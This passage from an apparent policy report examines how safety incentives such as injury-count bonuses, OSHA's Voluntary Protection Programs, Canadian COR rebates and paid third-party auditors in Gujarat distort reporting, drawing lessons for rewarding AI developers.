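British Columbia's insurer, WorkSafeBC, commissioned research on claim suppression. For *Estimates of the Nature and Extent of Claim Suppression*, Saunders, Cardoso and O'Grady (2020) surveyed 150 employers and 699 workers who reported a work-related injury or illness in the previous three years. WorkSafeBC staff also reviewed 1,043 claims it had accepted as involving no lost time and 601 lost-time claims that had failed or lapsed.

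Among workers who had lost at least two days, 54% had not claimed. The most common reasons were not knowing about the benefits or how to apply (40%) and thinking a claim was not worth the time (36%). Pressure, including pressure from colleagues, was a less common reason, mentioned by about 14% of those who did not claim.

Saunders and colleagues estimated that claim suppression affected between 3.7% and 13.0% of the injured workers they surveyed, and thought the lower end more likely. The low figure counts 26 people who missed two or more days of work and did not claim because they feared trouble or their employer pressured them. The high figure counts everyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them over it, whether or not they claimed. About a third of the workers who described such behaviour said their employer had also helped them file. The Institute for Work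 & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021) suggests that some front-line supervisors were acting against their employer's policy.

The files gave similar results. Between 4.1% and 12.1% of the no-lost-time claims contained signs that the worker had lost time, such as a doctor's estimate of more than six days before a return to work. Between 2.3% and 8.3% of the failed claims contained signs of possible pressure from the employer. None of these signs is proof. For example, a doctor might recommend a week off without knowing that the employer had already found the patient a desk job.

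These numbers allow a rough check on the Californian results. About 187 of the workers who lost two or more days did claim. If the 26 would also have claimed without experience rating, there would have been about 213 claims, so suppression on that scale would lower lost-time claims by about 12% without preventing any injuries. That is less than the 17% in California. Real prevention may explain some of the difference, but disputed and relabelled claims could explain all of it. The survey cannot show how much of the suppression was due to experience rating, since some employers would discourage claims anyway.

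Better enforcement would make suppression less attractive, but Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of British Columbia's compensation appeal tribunal, called the province's enforcement of the rules on reporting and suppression "virtually non-existent" in a review described in *WorkSafeBC Failures Major Embarrassment Report* (MacLeod, 2025). In Ontario, a 2012 report on the insurer's funding by Professor Arthurs described experience rating as a "moral crisis", according to *Experience rating*, a page by the campaigning group Injured Workers Online. The group says that Ontario nonetheless expanded experience rating in 2020.

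### Bonuses for crews

Many employers offer their staff a similar incentive, with a bonus or prize if few people report an injury. The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had one of these rate-based schemes in 2010. An estimated 14%, including some of the same firms, had a behaviour-based scheme, which rewards workers for things like reporting a near miss or suggesting an improvement.

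Few studies have examined whether injury-count bonuses cause under-reporting. GAO found six studies of incentive schemes. Only two looked at reporting, and neither found a relationship. One asked nurses how often their colleagues reported injuries, so it measured impressions rather than actual reports. Three other studies found that the schemes reduced injuries but did not determine how much of the reduction came from injuries going unreported. Several experts told GAO that schemes that reward low injury rates probably do discourage reporting. They had the same concern about post-accident drug and alcohol tests, which 56% of manufacturers used.

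In the British Columbia survey, 41% of workers who described suppression by their employer said that the employer ran an incentive scheme for an accident-free workplace, compared with 6.4% of the rest. The schemes did not necessarily cause the suppression, because employers willing to pressure injured workers may also be more likely to offer bonuses. But a group bonus gives everyone on a crew a reason to discourage an injured colleague from claiming, and five workers said that colleagues had urged them not to claim for fear of losing a bonus.

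The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, also uses injury records to choose which sites to inspect. A crew that hides injuries to protect its bonus therefore makes an inspection less likely.

### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the refinery's bonus scheme at the time. Cost categories made up 50% of the bonus and safety 10%. For 2003–2004, the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excluded deaths. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a senior executive that this rate was the "best ever". Three people died at the refinery that year, and BP still increased the site's bonuses.

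The injury rate mostly reflected personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts. The explosion was a failure of process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside pipes and tanks. Process safety at Texas City was getting worse, as escapes of material from equipment rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

BP had once rewarded process safety as well. Until 2003 the bonus formula included the number of process-safety tasks the site had completed, such as repairs called for by an audit. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager in charge of process safety linked the fall to dropping the measure from the formula. The bonus apparently influenced what people did, or at least what they recorded. Some of the tasks counted in the 95% may have been completed only on paper, because the Chemical Safety Board found a habit of ticking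 boxes at the refinery. Before the explosion, staff had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without doing them, and had certified an outdated version of the procedure as current.

BP appointed an independent panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its American refineries. As quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP "had achieved significant improvements in personal injury rates" but had not emphasised process safety. A summary by the U.S. Department of Energy adds that the injury data gave BP false confidence that it was dealing with process risks adequately. According to the Chemical Safety Board, senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because the injury rate had improved.

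The injury bonus was one of several causes of the disaster. BP and the refinery's previous owner had cut maintenance for years, and removing the injury measure would not have repaired any equipment. The same bonus scheme also gave cost five times the weight of safety. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the Chemical Safety Board also faulted OSHA, which, like BP, relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates and had failed to enforce its own process-safety standard at refineries like Texas City.

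### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

Five years later, a more elaborate formula failed in a similar way. Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) reported that the company nevertheless told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety by some statistical measures. Transocean later conceded that the remark "may have been insensitive".

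Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), a filing with the US financial regulator, explains how the formula produced that result. A quarter of each executive's bonus depended on safety, with half of that based on the rate of recordable incidents and half on an index of their potential severity. Both measures improved while deaths rose. The table uses the company's recalculated severity figure for 2008, which makes the three years comparable.

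| Year | Recordable incident rate | Severity index | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

The incident rate counted a death the same as any injury that needed more than minor first aid. The severity index was meant to correct this by giving 30 points to an incident that could kill, 7 to one that could keep someone off work for up to six months, and 1 to one that needed only first aid. The managers responsible for each rig assigned the points, subject to review by the company. Incidents across the fleet in 2010 totaled 7,133 points. Nine deaths at 30 points each come to 270, less than 4% of that total. The index would still have met its target for the year if another 17 workers had died, at 30 points each.

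Under the formula, the executives would have received 115% of their target bonus for safety, but the board's compensation committee set the payment for the incident rate to zero and reduced the safety bonus to 67.4% of target. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses, about $250,000 in all, to a fund for the victims' families (SkyTruth, *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families*, 2011).

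A committee that can overrule a bad formula is a useful safeguard, but it can also be lenient. The same committee cancelled the executives' entire annual bonus in 2009, after four deaths in separate accidents, but paid them 44.8% of their target bonus in 2010, after nine deaths and one of the worst oil spills in history.

### Why injury counts are a poor guide to disasters

Rewarding companies directly for avoiding disasters would not solve the problem, because disasters are too rare for a count of them to show whether the rewards work. Suppose each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster in any year, and a reward scheme halves that chance. Across 100 sites over ten years, the expected number of disasters would fall from 1 to 0.5.

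| Yearly risk at each site | Expected disasters | Chance of none | Chance of one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |

Ten years without a disaster would be unsurprising with or without the scheme, so nobody could tell from this record whether the scheme had even halved the risk. For an 80% chance of detecting a halving at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 47,000 site-years inside the scheme and as many outside it. With 100 sites in each group, that would take 470 years. Ten AI developers would need a century to accumulate just 1,000 developer-years.

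The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, also warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and may itself make people complacent.

Changes in the rate of ordinary injuries are much easier to detect than changes in the rate of disasters. If each site has ten injuries a year, 1,000 site-years produce 10,000, and a drop to 5,000 would be obvious. The injury rate could stand in for the disaster rate if the same failings caused both. Some failings, such as poor supervision or exhausted staff, probably do contribute to both, but a safety measure can reduce injuries without making a disaster less likely. For example, a handrail prevents falls but has no effect on a corroded pipe.

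A hypothetical refinery has 100 recorded injuries a year, 98 from falls, cuts and similar accidents and two from leaks or fires. A safety campaign cuts the first group by a fifth, to about 78. Meanwhile, the equipment deteriorates and injuries from leaks and fires double to four. Everyone earns a bonus because the total has fallen to 82, even though the kind of failure that could destroy the refinery has become twice as common.

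A better approach is to count events with the same causes as the disaster that happen more often. Leaks at Texas City rose from 399 to 607, an increase far too large to be chance. After the explosion, the oil industry adopted a voluntary standard with four tiers of such indicators, from actual releases to early signs of weakness like overdue inspections. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered the framework useful but noted that only the first two tiers were standardised as rates, so companies could not compare themselves on the earliest warnings.

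But paying for fewer leaks would also encourage under-reporting. The fuel that exploded at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 had escaped through a vent system involved in eight earlier incidents. Three of those were never entered in any BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. The site's business plan for 2005 contained a warning that it was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Leaks did not count towards the refinery's bonus at the time. If they had, staff would have had another reason not to report them.

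## Recognition and rebates for audited safety systems in the United States and Canada

Bonuses for low injury counts give people a reason to hide injuries. Some regulators and insurers instead reward a firm's safety management system, which is how it finds hazards, trains workers and investigates accidents. An auditor visits the workplace, interviews staff and checks records. A firm that passes receives a certificate or a place in a scheme. In the United States, the federal scheme offers mostly prestige and fewer inspections. Canadian provinces offer a rebate on workers' compensation premiums. Researchers there have compared thousands of certified firms with similar uncertified ones.

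### A flag and fewer inspections

OSHA launched the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982 to recognise worksites that go beyond its rules. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit for Congress, describes the entry conditions at the time. A site needed a safety management system that had operated for at least a year and injury rates below its industry's average. It could not join during an OSHA enforcement action or if OSHA had cited it for a wilful violation in the previous three years.

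Three to five OSHA staff then spent about four days at the site, interviewing workers and managers, walking through the facilities and checking injury records. Trained volunteers from other member companies did some of this work. Nearly all federally managed members belonged to the top tier, called Star. OSHA reviewed Star sites again every three to five years, and the sites assessed themselves once a year between reviews.

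OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) reward a mixture of safety practices and outcomes. A new member site receives a plaque and a flag, and OSHA removes it from the list for routine inspections. OSHA still inspects the site after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

### Why members would look safer even if VPP did nothing

OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2021 Injury and Illness Rates* puts the average injury rate at 1,232 sites in the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) 53% below that of their industries. The gap was 51% in the *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2019 Injury and Illness Rates*. Arbel uses a figure of about 50% to argue for rewarding AI companies. But a site needs a below-average injury rate to join VPP, so members would have lower injury rates than their industries even if VPP had no effect.

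If half the sites in an industry have a true rate of 2 injuries per 100 workers a year and the other half have a rate of 6, the industry average is 4. If all the safer sites join and the others cannot, members' injury rate is 50% below the average on their first day. The table shows how little that gap would change if joining then made members safer or more dangerous.

| Effect of joining on members' injuries | Members' rate | Industry average | Members below average by |
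|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more injuries | 2.2 | 4.1 | 46% |
| No effect | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 20% fewer injuries | 1.6 | 3.8 | 58% |

Nobody can tell which row is true from a gap of about 50% without knowing how safe the members were before they joined. OSHA still uses the gap to calculate the number of injuries "avoided", which it put at 4,035 in 2021. In the example, the same calculation would credit VPP with avoiding two injuries per 100 workers each year when it had prevented none.

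Luck also helps sites qualify, especially small ones. A site with 50 workers and average risk, at 4 injuries per 100 workers a year, would average six injuries in three years. It has about a 45% chance of five or fewer, which would put it below the industry average. Sites that qualified this way would have entry records averaging 36% below their industry, despite being no safer than average. Their rates would rise again after they joined, so even a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, this time by making VPP look harmful.

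Members also report their own injury rates. In 2021, 542 of the 1,232 sites recorded no injuries. Many sites are small enough for this to be believable. OSHA's figures imply that members average about 1 injury per 100 workers a year, and at that rate a site with 50 workers would have no injuries in about 60% of years. But someone outside the company would have to check the records to confirm that they are accurate.

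### What the auditors found

GAO checked the reported rates using the files of 184 randomly chosen Star sites. Among the sites where it could compare the reported rate with the one OSHA's reviewers noted on their visit, the two differed at 35%. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. GAO does not say how many of the errors made a site look safer than it was, so some may have been clerical. The reviewers' figures were not very reliable either, because in almost 80% of cases they had not obtained the written approval needed to see workers' medical records.

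In 2007, 12% of member sites reported a three-year average rate above their industry's on at least one measure. One reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another had been above its industry's average in each of the previous four years and was still a Star site.

GAO also looked at the 30 member sites where 32 workers died between January 2003 and August 2008. It did not calculate a death rate, and some deaths would be likely among hundreds of thousands of workers even at unusually safe sites. The more damaging finding is that the VPP files contained no record of the reviews OSHA required after a death, in which regional staff were to examine the site's safety system and decide whether it should stay in VPP. GAO learned from interviews that five sites had withdrawn, OSHA had put five on probation for a year, 17 had stayed in until their next scheduled review, and OSHA had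 not finished investigating the other three. One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept its Star status after receiving ten citations in connection with a death, including seven for serious violations and one for discrepancies in its injury logs.

OSHA had reason to be lenient with member sites, because it measured its success by how many there were. It set each region a target for admitting new sites, and membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. In 2008 OSHA also relaxed the condition on injury rates, letting a site compare its latest rate with the industry average from any of the three most recent years.

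In 2004, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) find out whether its Voluntary Protection Programs worked. OSHA hired the polling company Gallup, which sent a questionnaire to all 834 federally managed members. Only 34% completed it. Nobody checked the injury data they supplied, and Gallup did not account for other influences on injury rates. Two-thirds of the resulting report concerned members' mentoring and outreach. GAO judged the findings unreliable. OSHA said it had no plans for another evaluation because members' low injury rates were the best measure of success.

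Workers at member sites gave GAO mixed accounts. Some said that joining had led their employer to fix hazards they had complained about for years. Others said that standards could slip after admission, or that managers used the injury-rate condition to pressure people not to report injuries.

The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, later found cases in OSHA's accident files of sites that had not been following their written safety procedures. Inspectors discovered this after an explosion at a Tropicana plant, a chemical spill at a Bayer plant and a death at an army depot. These cases all came from sites that had had accidents, so they don't show how common the problem was. At a ConocoPhillips refinery in Oklahoma, a union representative said that the old combative atmosphere returned "once they got the flag". VPP requires the support of any union at the site, so the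 refinery had to leave in 2007 after the union withdrew its support. This veto is a useful check because workers see the plant every day.

### VPP in 2026

VPP is still running, and OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) took effect on 16 June. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems*, the manual replaces a version from January 2020 and expands the required safety system from four elements to seven. It also creates two honours, Elite for members with at least 15 consecutive years as a Star site and Emeritus for former members with at least 25.

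Sites that handle highly hazardous chemicals must answer extra questions about process safety when they apply, every year afterwards, and during OSHA's visits. This is a sensible precaution after Texas City, where the injury record was good even as control of flammable materials got worse. OSHA's regional managers must also ask for an explanation if a site's injury rate rises or falls substantially, and a sudden fall can be a sign of under-reporting.

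The manual leaves the older weaknesses largely in place. Regional administrators recommend whether a site should be admitted, but they must also "actively promote" VPP. Headquarters must review members' injury statistics each year "to determine program impact", the method GAO rejected in 2009.

### Canada's rebate for passing an audit

Canada's Certificate of Recognition, or COR, began in Alberta in the 1990s and spread to most provinces. British Columbia gives certified firms a 10% rebate on their workers' compensation premiums. Alberta offers up to 20%, but a firm must also bring its claim costs below a predicted level, so the province rewards an outcome as well as the audit. Many large construction and energy companies there accept bids only from certified contractors, and being able to bid may be worth more to a small contractor than the rebate.

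*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) describes how certification works in Alberta. An external auditor scores the firm's safety system, and the pass mark is normally 80%. The certificate lasts three years, and the firm audits itself in the two years between external audits. The number of certified employers in Alberta grew from 1,400 in 1998 to 10,722 in 2015. By 2016 certified employers covered 47% of the province's workforce, and the insurer expected to refund more than $72 million that year.

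Firms choose whether to seek certification, so simply comparing certified and uncertified firms would raise the same selection problem as with VPP. McLeod and colleagues therefore combined difference-in-differences with matching. For each firm that became certified, they looked for uncertified firms of similar size in the same branch of industry, with a similar industry premium rate in the same year. This gave them 14,377 certified firms and 11,338 uncertified ones, some of which were matched to several certified firms. Their statistical model also adjusted for factors such as industry and firm size.

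The result is a ratio of two changes:

(certified firms' rate after ÷ before) ÷ (uncertified firms' rate after ÷ before)

For injuries that cost a worker time off the job, the ratio in Alberta between 2001 and 2015 was 0.86, meaning that certified firms' injury rate was 14% lower than if it had changed by the same proportion as uncertified firms' rate. For example, if the uncertified firms' rate fell from 4 to 3 injuries per 100 workers, a certified firm that also started at 4 would end at about 2.6.

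Unlike VPP members, the certified firms were not noticeably safer to begin with. Their adjusted lost-time injury rate before certification was about 2% higher than that of the uncertified firms, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This rules out the simplest selection effect, in which safer firms are the ones that seek certification. But a firm might seek certification just when a new owner or safety manager is already improving safety, and it would then improve faster than its match even if certification had no effect. McLeod and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

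### Results in four provinces

The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that lost-time injury rates fell by 12–14% more at certified firms than at uncertified firms across British Columbia and Alberta. In British Columbia, the researchers matched 5,224 certified firms with 4,334 uncertified firms. The effect was stronger in later years, and in Alberta it grew from 12% in 2001–2005 to 21% in 2011–2015.

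Later studies found larger effects. ConstructConnect, a construction news service, reported McLeod's estimate of about 20% for Saskatchewan and a preliminary result of 28% for Ontario. The Ontario study compared 346 certified construction firms with 310 similar firms from 2012 to 2019. McLeod suggested that Ontario's effect looked bigger partly because its construction firms already had lower injury rates, so preventing the same number of injuries was a larger percentage reduction. The Ontario study was much smaller than Alberta's, and the association that runs Ontario's certificate paid for it. The study has since appeared in a scientific journal as Macpherson and McLeod's *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…* (2026).

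*Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) is the journal version of the 2018 report on Alberta. It has the same numbers of firms and the same main results, so it should not count as a second confirmation. The same research group led the evaluations in all four provinces, so a flaw in its method would probably affect every result.

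The effect of certification varied by industry and province in ways that are hard to explain if the certificate itself makes firms safer. Certified transport firms in Alberta had 20% fewer lost-time injuries than expected, but there was no effect in British Columbia. In forestry, there was a clear effect in British Columbia and none in Alberta. The quality of the local auditors may matter, or the kinds of firms that sign up may differ.

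### Less time off, but nearly as many injuries

The largest doubt about COR concerns less serious injuries. The Alberta researchers counted lost-time injuries and also all disabling injuries, which include both lost-time injuries and those for which the employer gave the worker modified duties. The lost-time injury rate fell by 14% more at certified firms, but the disabling injury rate fell by only 3% more.

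Suppose that certified firms would have had 100 disabling injuries without the certificate, half leading to lost time and half to modified duties. With the measured effects, they would have 97 disabling injuries, 43 with lost time and 54 with modified duties. Four of the seven lost-time injuries that seem to have disappeared would have become modified-duty cases.

McLeod and colleagues offer two explanations. Certified firms may have made injuries less severe, so that a worker sprains a wrist instead of breaking it. Or injuries may have been just as severe, but the firms got better at finding light work for injured people. Alberta's rebate depends on claim costs, so firms have a direct reason to do this. Firms may also have suppressed claims outright, which would lower both rates.

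Two results suggest that at least some of the improvement was real. In 2011–2015, disabling injuries in Alberta fell by 13% more at certified firms, and moving cases from one part of this category to another cannot reduce its total. In British Columbia, certification reduced serious injuries but had no effect on injuries that needed only medical treatment. An earlier study there, which McLeod and colleagues summarise, put that reduction at 14–17% in 2009–2012. Relabelling is a less convincing explanation for a fall in serious injuries, because an employer can offer desk work to someone with a sprained ankle much more easily than to someone with a crushed hand.

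### Very small firms and perfect scores

Alberta has a simpler certificate for employers with up to ten workers. It had little or no effect on injuries, and firms that scored higher on its audit were no safer than those that scored lower. Almost half of these audits gave a perfect score, so the scores could not be used to separate the safer firms in that half from the more dangerous ones, and firms with full marks had no reason to improve. Very small firms may also lack the staff to run a formal safety system. But small firms can still improve, since lost-time injuries fell by 9% across all certified firms with fewer than 20 workers.

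In the standard scheme, audit scores did predict injuries. McLeod (2019), in *The effectiveness of COR in preventing work injury*, examined the 14 elements of the audit that British Columbia's construction firms use. According to the Institute for Work & Health, six of these accounted for most of the difference in injury rates between high- and low-scoring firms. The table compares three elements strongly linked to injuries with three that had little or no link. The last two columns show how much higher or lower the injury rate was at the firms that scored worst on each element.

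| Element of the audit | Share of total marks | Serious injuries | Short-term disability claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations and reporting | 9% | +53% | +51% |
| Hazard assessment and control | 13% | +28% | +49% |
| Training and communication | 14% | +19% | +41% |
| Company safety policy | 8% | +14% | +4% |
| Company rules | 3% | −3% | +3% |
| Safe work practices | 5% | +4% | −7% |

The pattern fits the idea that documents are a poor guide to safety and continuing activity is a better one. A firm can write a policy or a set of rules once and file it, but to score well on investigations it has to respond every time something goes wrong. The pattern is only a correlation, though, and some elements may predict little because almost every firm scores well on them. If every firm in the sample had a good safety policy, for example, the policy could be essential and still have no statistical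 link to injuries.

Among construction firms, external audit scores were consistently related to injury rates, but the relationship was much weaker for self-audit scores. Certified firms in Alberta rely on their own audits in two of every three years.

### A rebate for each step

In November 2019, Ontario's insurer introduced the Health and Safety Excellence program, which lets a firm choose safety topics, gives it up to a year to complete them, and pays a premium rebate as it progresses. This should suit firms that are far from passing a full audit. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, matched 1,680 participating firms with the same number of non-participating firms and followed them for up to four years.

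Participation had no statistically significant overall effect on lost-time injuries. When the researchers excluded COVID-19 claims, the rate fell by 9% more among firms that joined in the first five months and by 11% more among those that joined in the following year. Excluding these claims is reasonable because the insurer designed the programme for ordinary workplace hazards. But the insurer added pandemic topics in 2020, and there is no sign that they reduced infections at participating firms.

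The strongest effect was in manufacturing, where lost-time injuries other than COVID-19 fell 19% more at participating firms than at others. The researchers found no clear effect in construction, in healthcare or among smaller firms. They also cautioned that, as in Alberta, firms may have learned to handle claims better and so recorded fewer of them as lost time.

### Certification without a government rebate

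Many companies have sought safety certificates even though no insurer or regulator offered them a rebate. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for safety management systems. Private bodies audited companies against it for a fee until ISO 45001 replaced it. A company might want the certificate to win customers, or because its managers thought the system useful.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* that American establishments that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than others, a selection effect, and that their injuries fell further after certification. Sivaraj and colleagues, who summarise several studies of the standard, put this further fall at 20–24%. A customer can therefore expect fewer injuries at a certified supplier than at an uncertified one, but certification accounts for only part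 of the difference.

For Europe, Sivaraj and colleagues cite accident reductions of 15% in Denmark, from a study of 13,102 workplaces, and 1.5% in Spain. A separate Spanish study of 5,147 firms, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), found only a weak relationship between certification and accidents. These studies counted different kinds of accident and used different methods, so the differences in their results do not necessarily mean that the standard worked better in one country than another.

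Evidence on the newer standard, ISO 45001, is thin. Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, matched certified and uncertified Korean workplaces in a 2021 survey. The certified workplaces had internal environments more favourable to safety, but their numbers of injuries and deaths did not differ significantly from those of uncertified workplaces. Symbolic compliance would produce this result, but so would dangerous workplaces seeking certification and then improving until they were average. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

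### What an inspection achieves

Every study of a voluntary scheme faces a selection problem, but regulators can avoid it by choosing workplaces at random. California's workplace-safety regulator did this for some of its inspections in high-hazard industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injury rates at the inspected ones fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The study found no evidence that inspections harmed employment, sales or firms' survival.

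Workplaces were inspected at random, so a better manager or an existing plan to improve is unlikely to explain the difference. Employers could still have underreported injuries after an inspection. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would reduce the number of reported injuries more than their cost. In fact, the cost fell more. The 9.4% effect is smaller than most of the Canadian estimates for certification, but it is much better established.

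This suggests that VPP's exemption from routine inspections has a substantial downside, although inspectors would probably find less to correct at a typical VPP site than at a high-hazard workplace in California. OSHA can also argue that skipping safe factories gives inspectors time to visit dangerous ones, but admitting members takes staff time too. Each approval takes three to five staff four days, so the 230 sites that OSHA approved in fiscal year 2008 would have required about 2,800 to 4,600 staff-days. GAO concluded that VPP's growth was reducing the resources available for checking other workplaces.

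The law professor Cynthia Estlund told the Center for Public Integrity that one way to prevent cosmetic compliance is to ensure that "no company is insulated from scrutiny". OSHA could keep a randomly chosen tenth of the members of its recognition program on the routine inspection list each year. Inspectors would check those members' injury records, and comparing later injuries at the inspected and exempt sites would show whether the exemption was making workers less safe.

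## Auditors paid by the firms they audit, an experiment in Gujarat

A Canadian insurer that gives rebates to certified firms relies on the auditors who passed them. If auditors pass firms that should fail, the insurer pays for safety it doesn't get, and firms learn they can earn the rebate without doing the safety work. In the two-effort model, a more lenient auditor raises *g*, the number of points each unit of presentation earns.

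In many schemes the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, as AI developers may do with the bodies that verify their systems. The firm wants a pass and can hire someone else next year if it doesn't get one, so a strict auditor risks losing clients to auditors known to be lenient. Rewards make a lenient auditor worth more to the firm. If an audit costs $3,000 and the certificate brings $20,000 a year in rebates, a firm that might fail would gladly pay a lenient auditor double.

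It is usually hard to know how much this distorts audits, because nobody repeats the auditors' measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a two-year experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did repeat them, working with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### The old audit system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, because inspections seemed to be failing. In the part of the scheme that Duflo and colleagues studied, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

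The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew their approval from the Board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not win anyone's trust. In a teaching case on the scheme (HKS Case Program, 2016), one official said the Board had a "gut feeling" that some auditors were holding back but had no proof. Plant owners sued in 2005 to end the audits, complaining that the Board never used the reports, and lost in 2010. Their complaint was justified, since the Board barely reviewed the reports and considered them too unreliable to use.

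The clearest sign of trouble was that plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 (roughly $850). At the average price, an auditor who took every sample would have lost money, while one who made up the readings could charge less than honest competitors and still make a profit. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report on the experiment, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing business, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

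### How the experiment worked

The researchers drew up a provisional list of 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half of them to a new audit system. They then collected more information about the plants and removed those that the audit rules did not cover, using the same criteria in both groups. This left 233 plants under the new system and 240 under the old one. About nine in ten were textile plants.

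The new system made several changes at once in 2009. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

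In 2010 the researchers also began to pay auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors had no warning, and the Board did not see the results. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had not submitted an audit.

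### What the auditors had been reporting

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and droplets in boiler smoke. Researchers who re-checked the plants found that 59% did. They gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the figure for the whole group may not be exactly 59%, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

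The table covers all the pollutants in the comparison, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: re-checks | New system: auditors | New system: re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new system cut this by 23 points, or about 80%. It also cut under-reporting in the average reading by nearly 70%.

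The second row of the table shows how the auditors had been misreporting. Their readings bunched just below the limit, most of all for particulates, where 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met, the re-checks would have bunched there too.

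The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors probably often skipped the measurement and wrote down a plausible number. An auditor who measured and only wanted to flatter clients would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse. A made-up reading slightly under the limit keeps the client out of trouble and stands out less than a very low one.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some could have turned on their pollution controls for the day. That might account for part of the gap between audits and re-checks, but it would not explain the missing low readings or why the gap shrank under the new system, where plants also knew the dates.

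Anyone who runs a reward scheme can look for bunching in records they already have. Alberta's insurer, for example, could see whether safety audit scores bunch just above the 80% pass mark. Some bunching would be legitimate, since firms may fix problems until they pass and then stop. The insurer would therefore still need to re-check some firms, starting with those just above the mark.

### The same auditors, under different rules

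Nine of 42 audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second, so the researchers could compare each firm's reporting at different plants. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the difference in reporting was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

This is encouraging, because some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client. In Gujarat, at least, auditors could report truthfully when they had an incentive to. But the new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while 14% of readings in the re-checks fell there.

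### Why the plants polluted less

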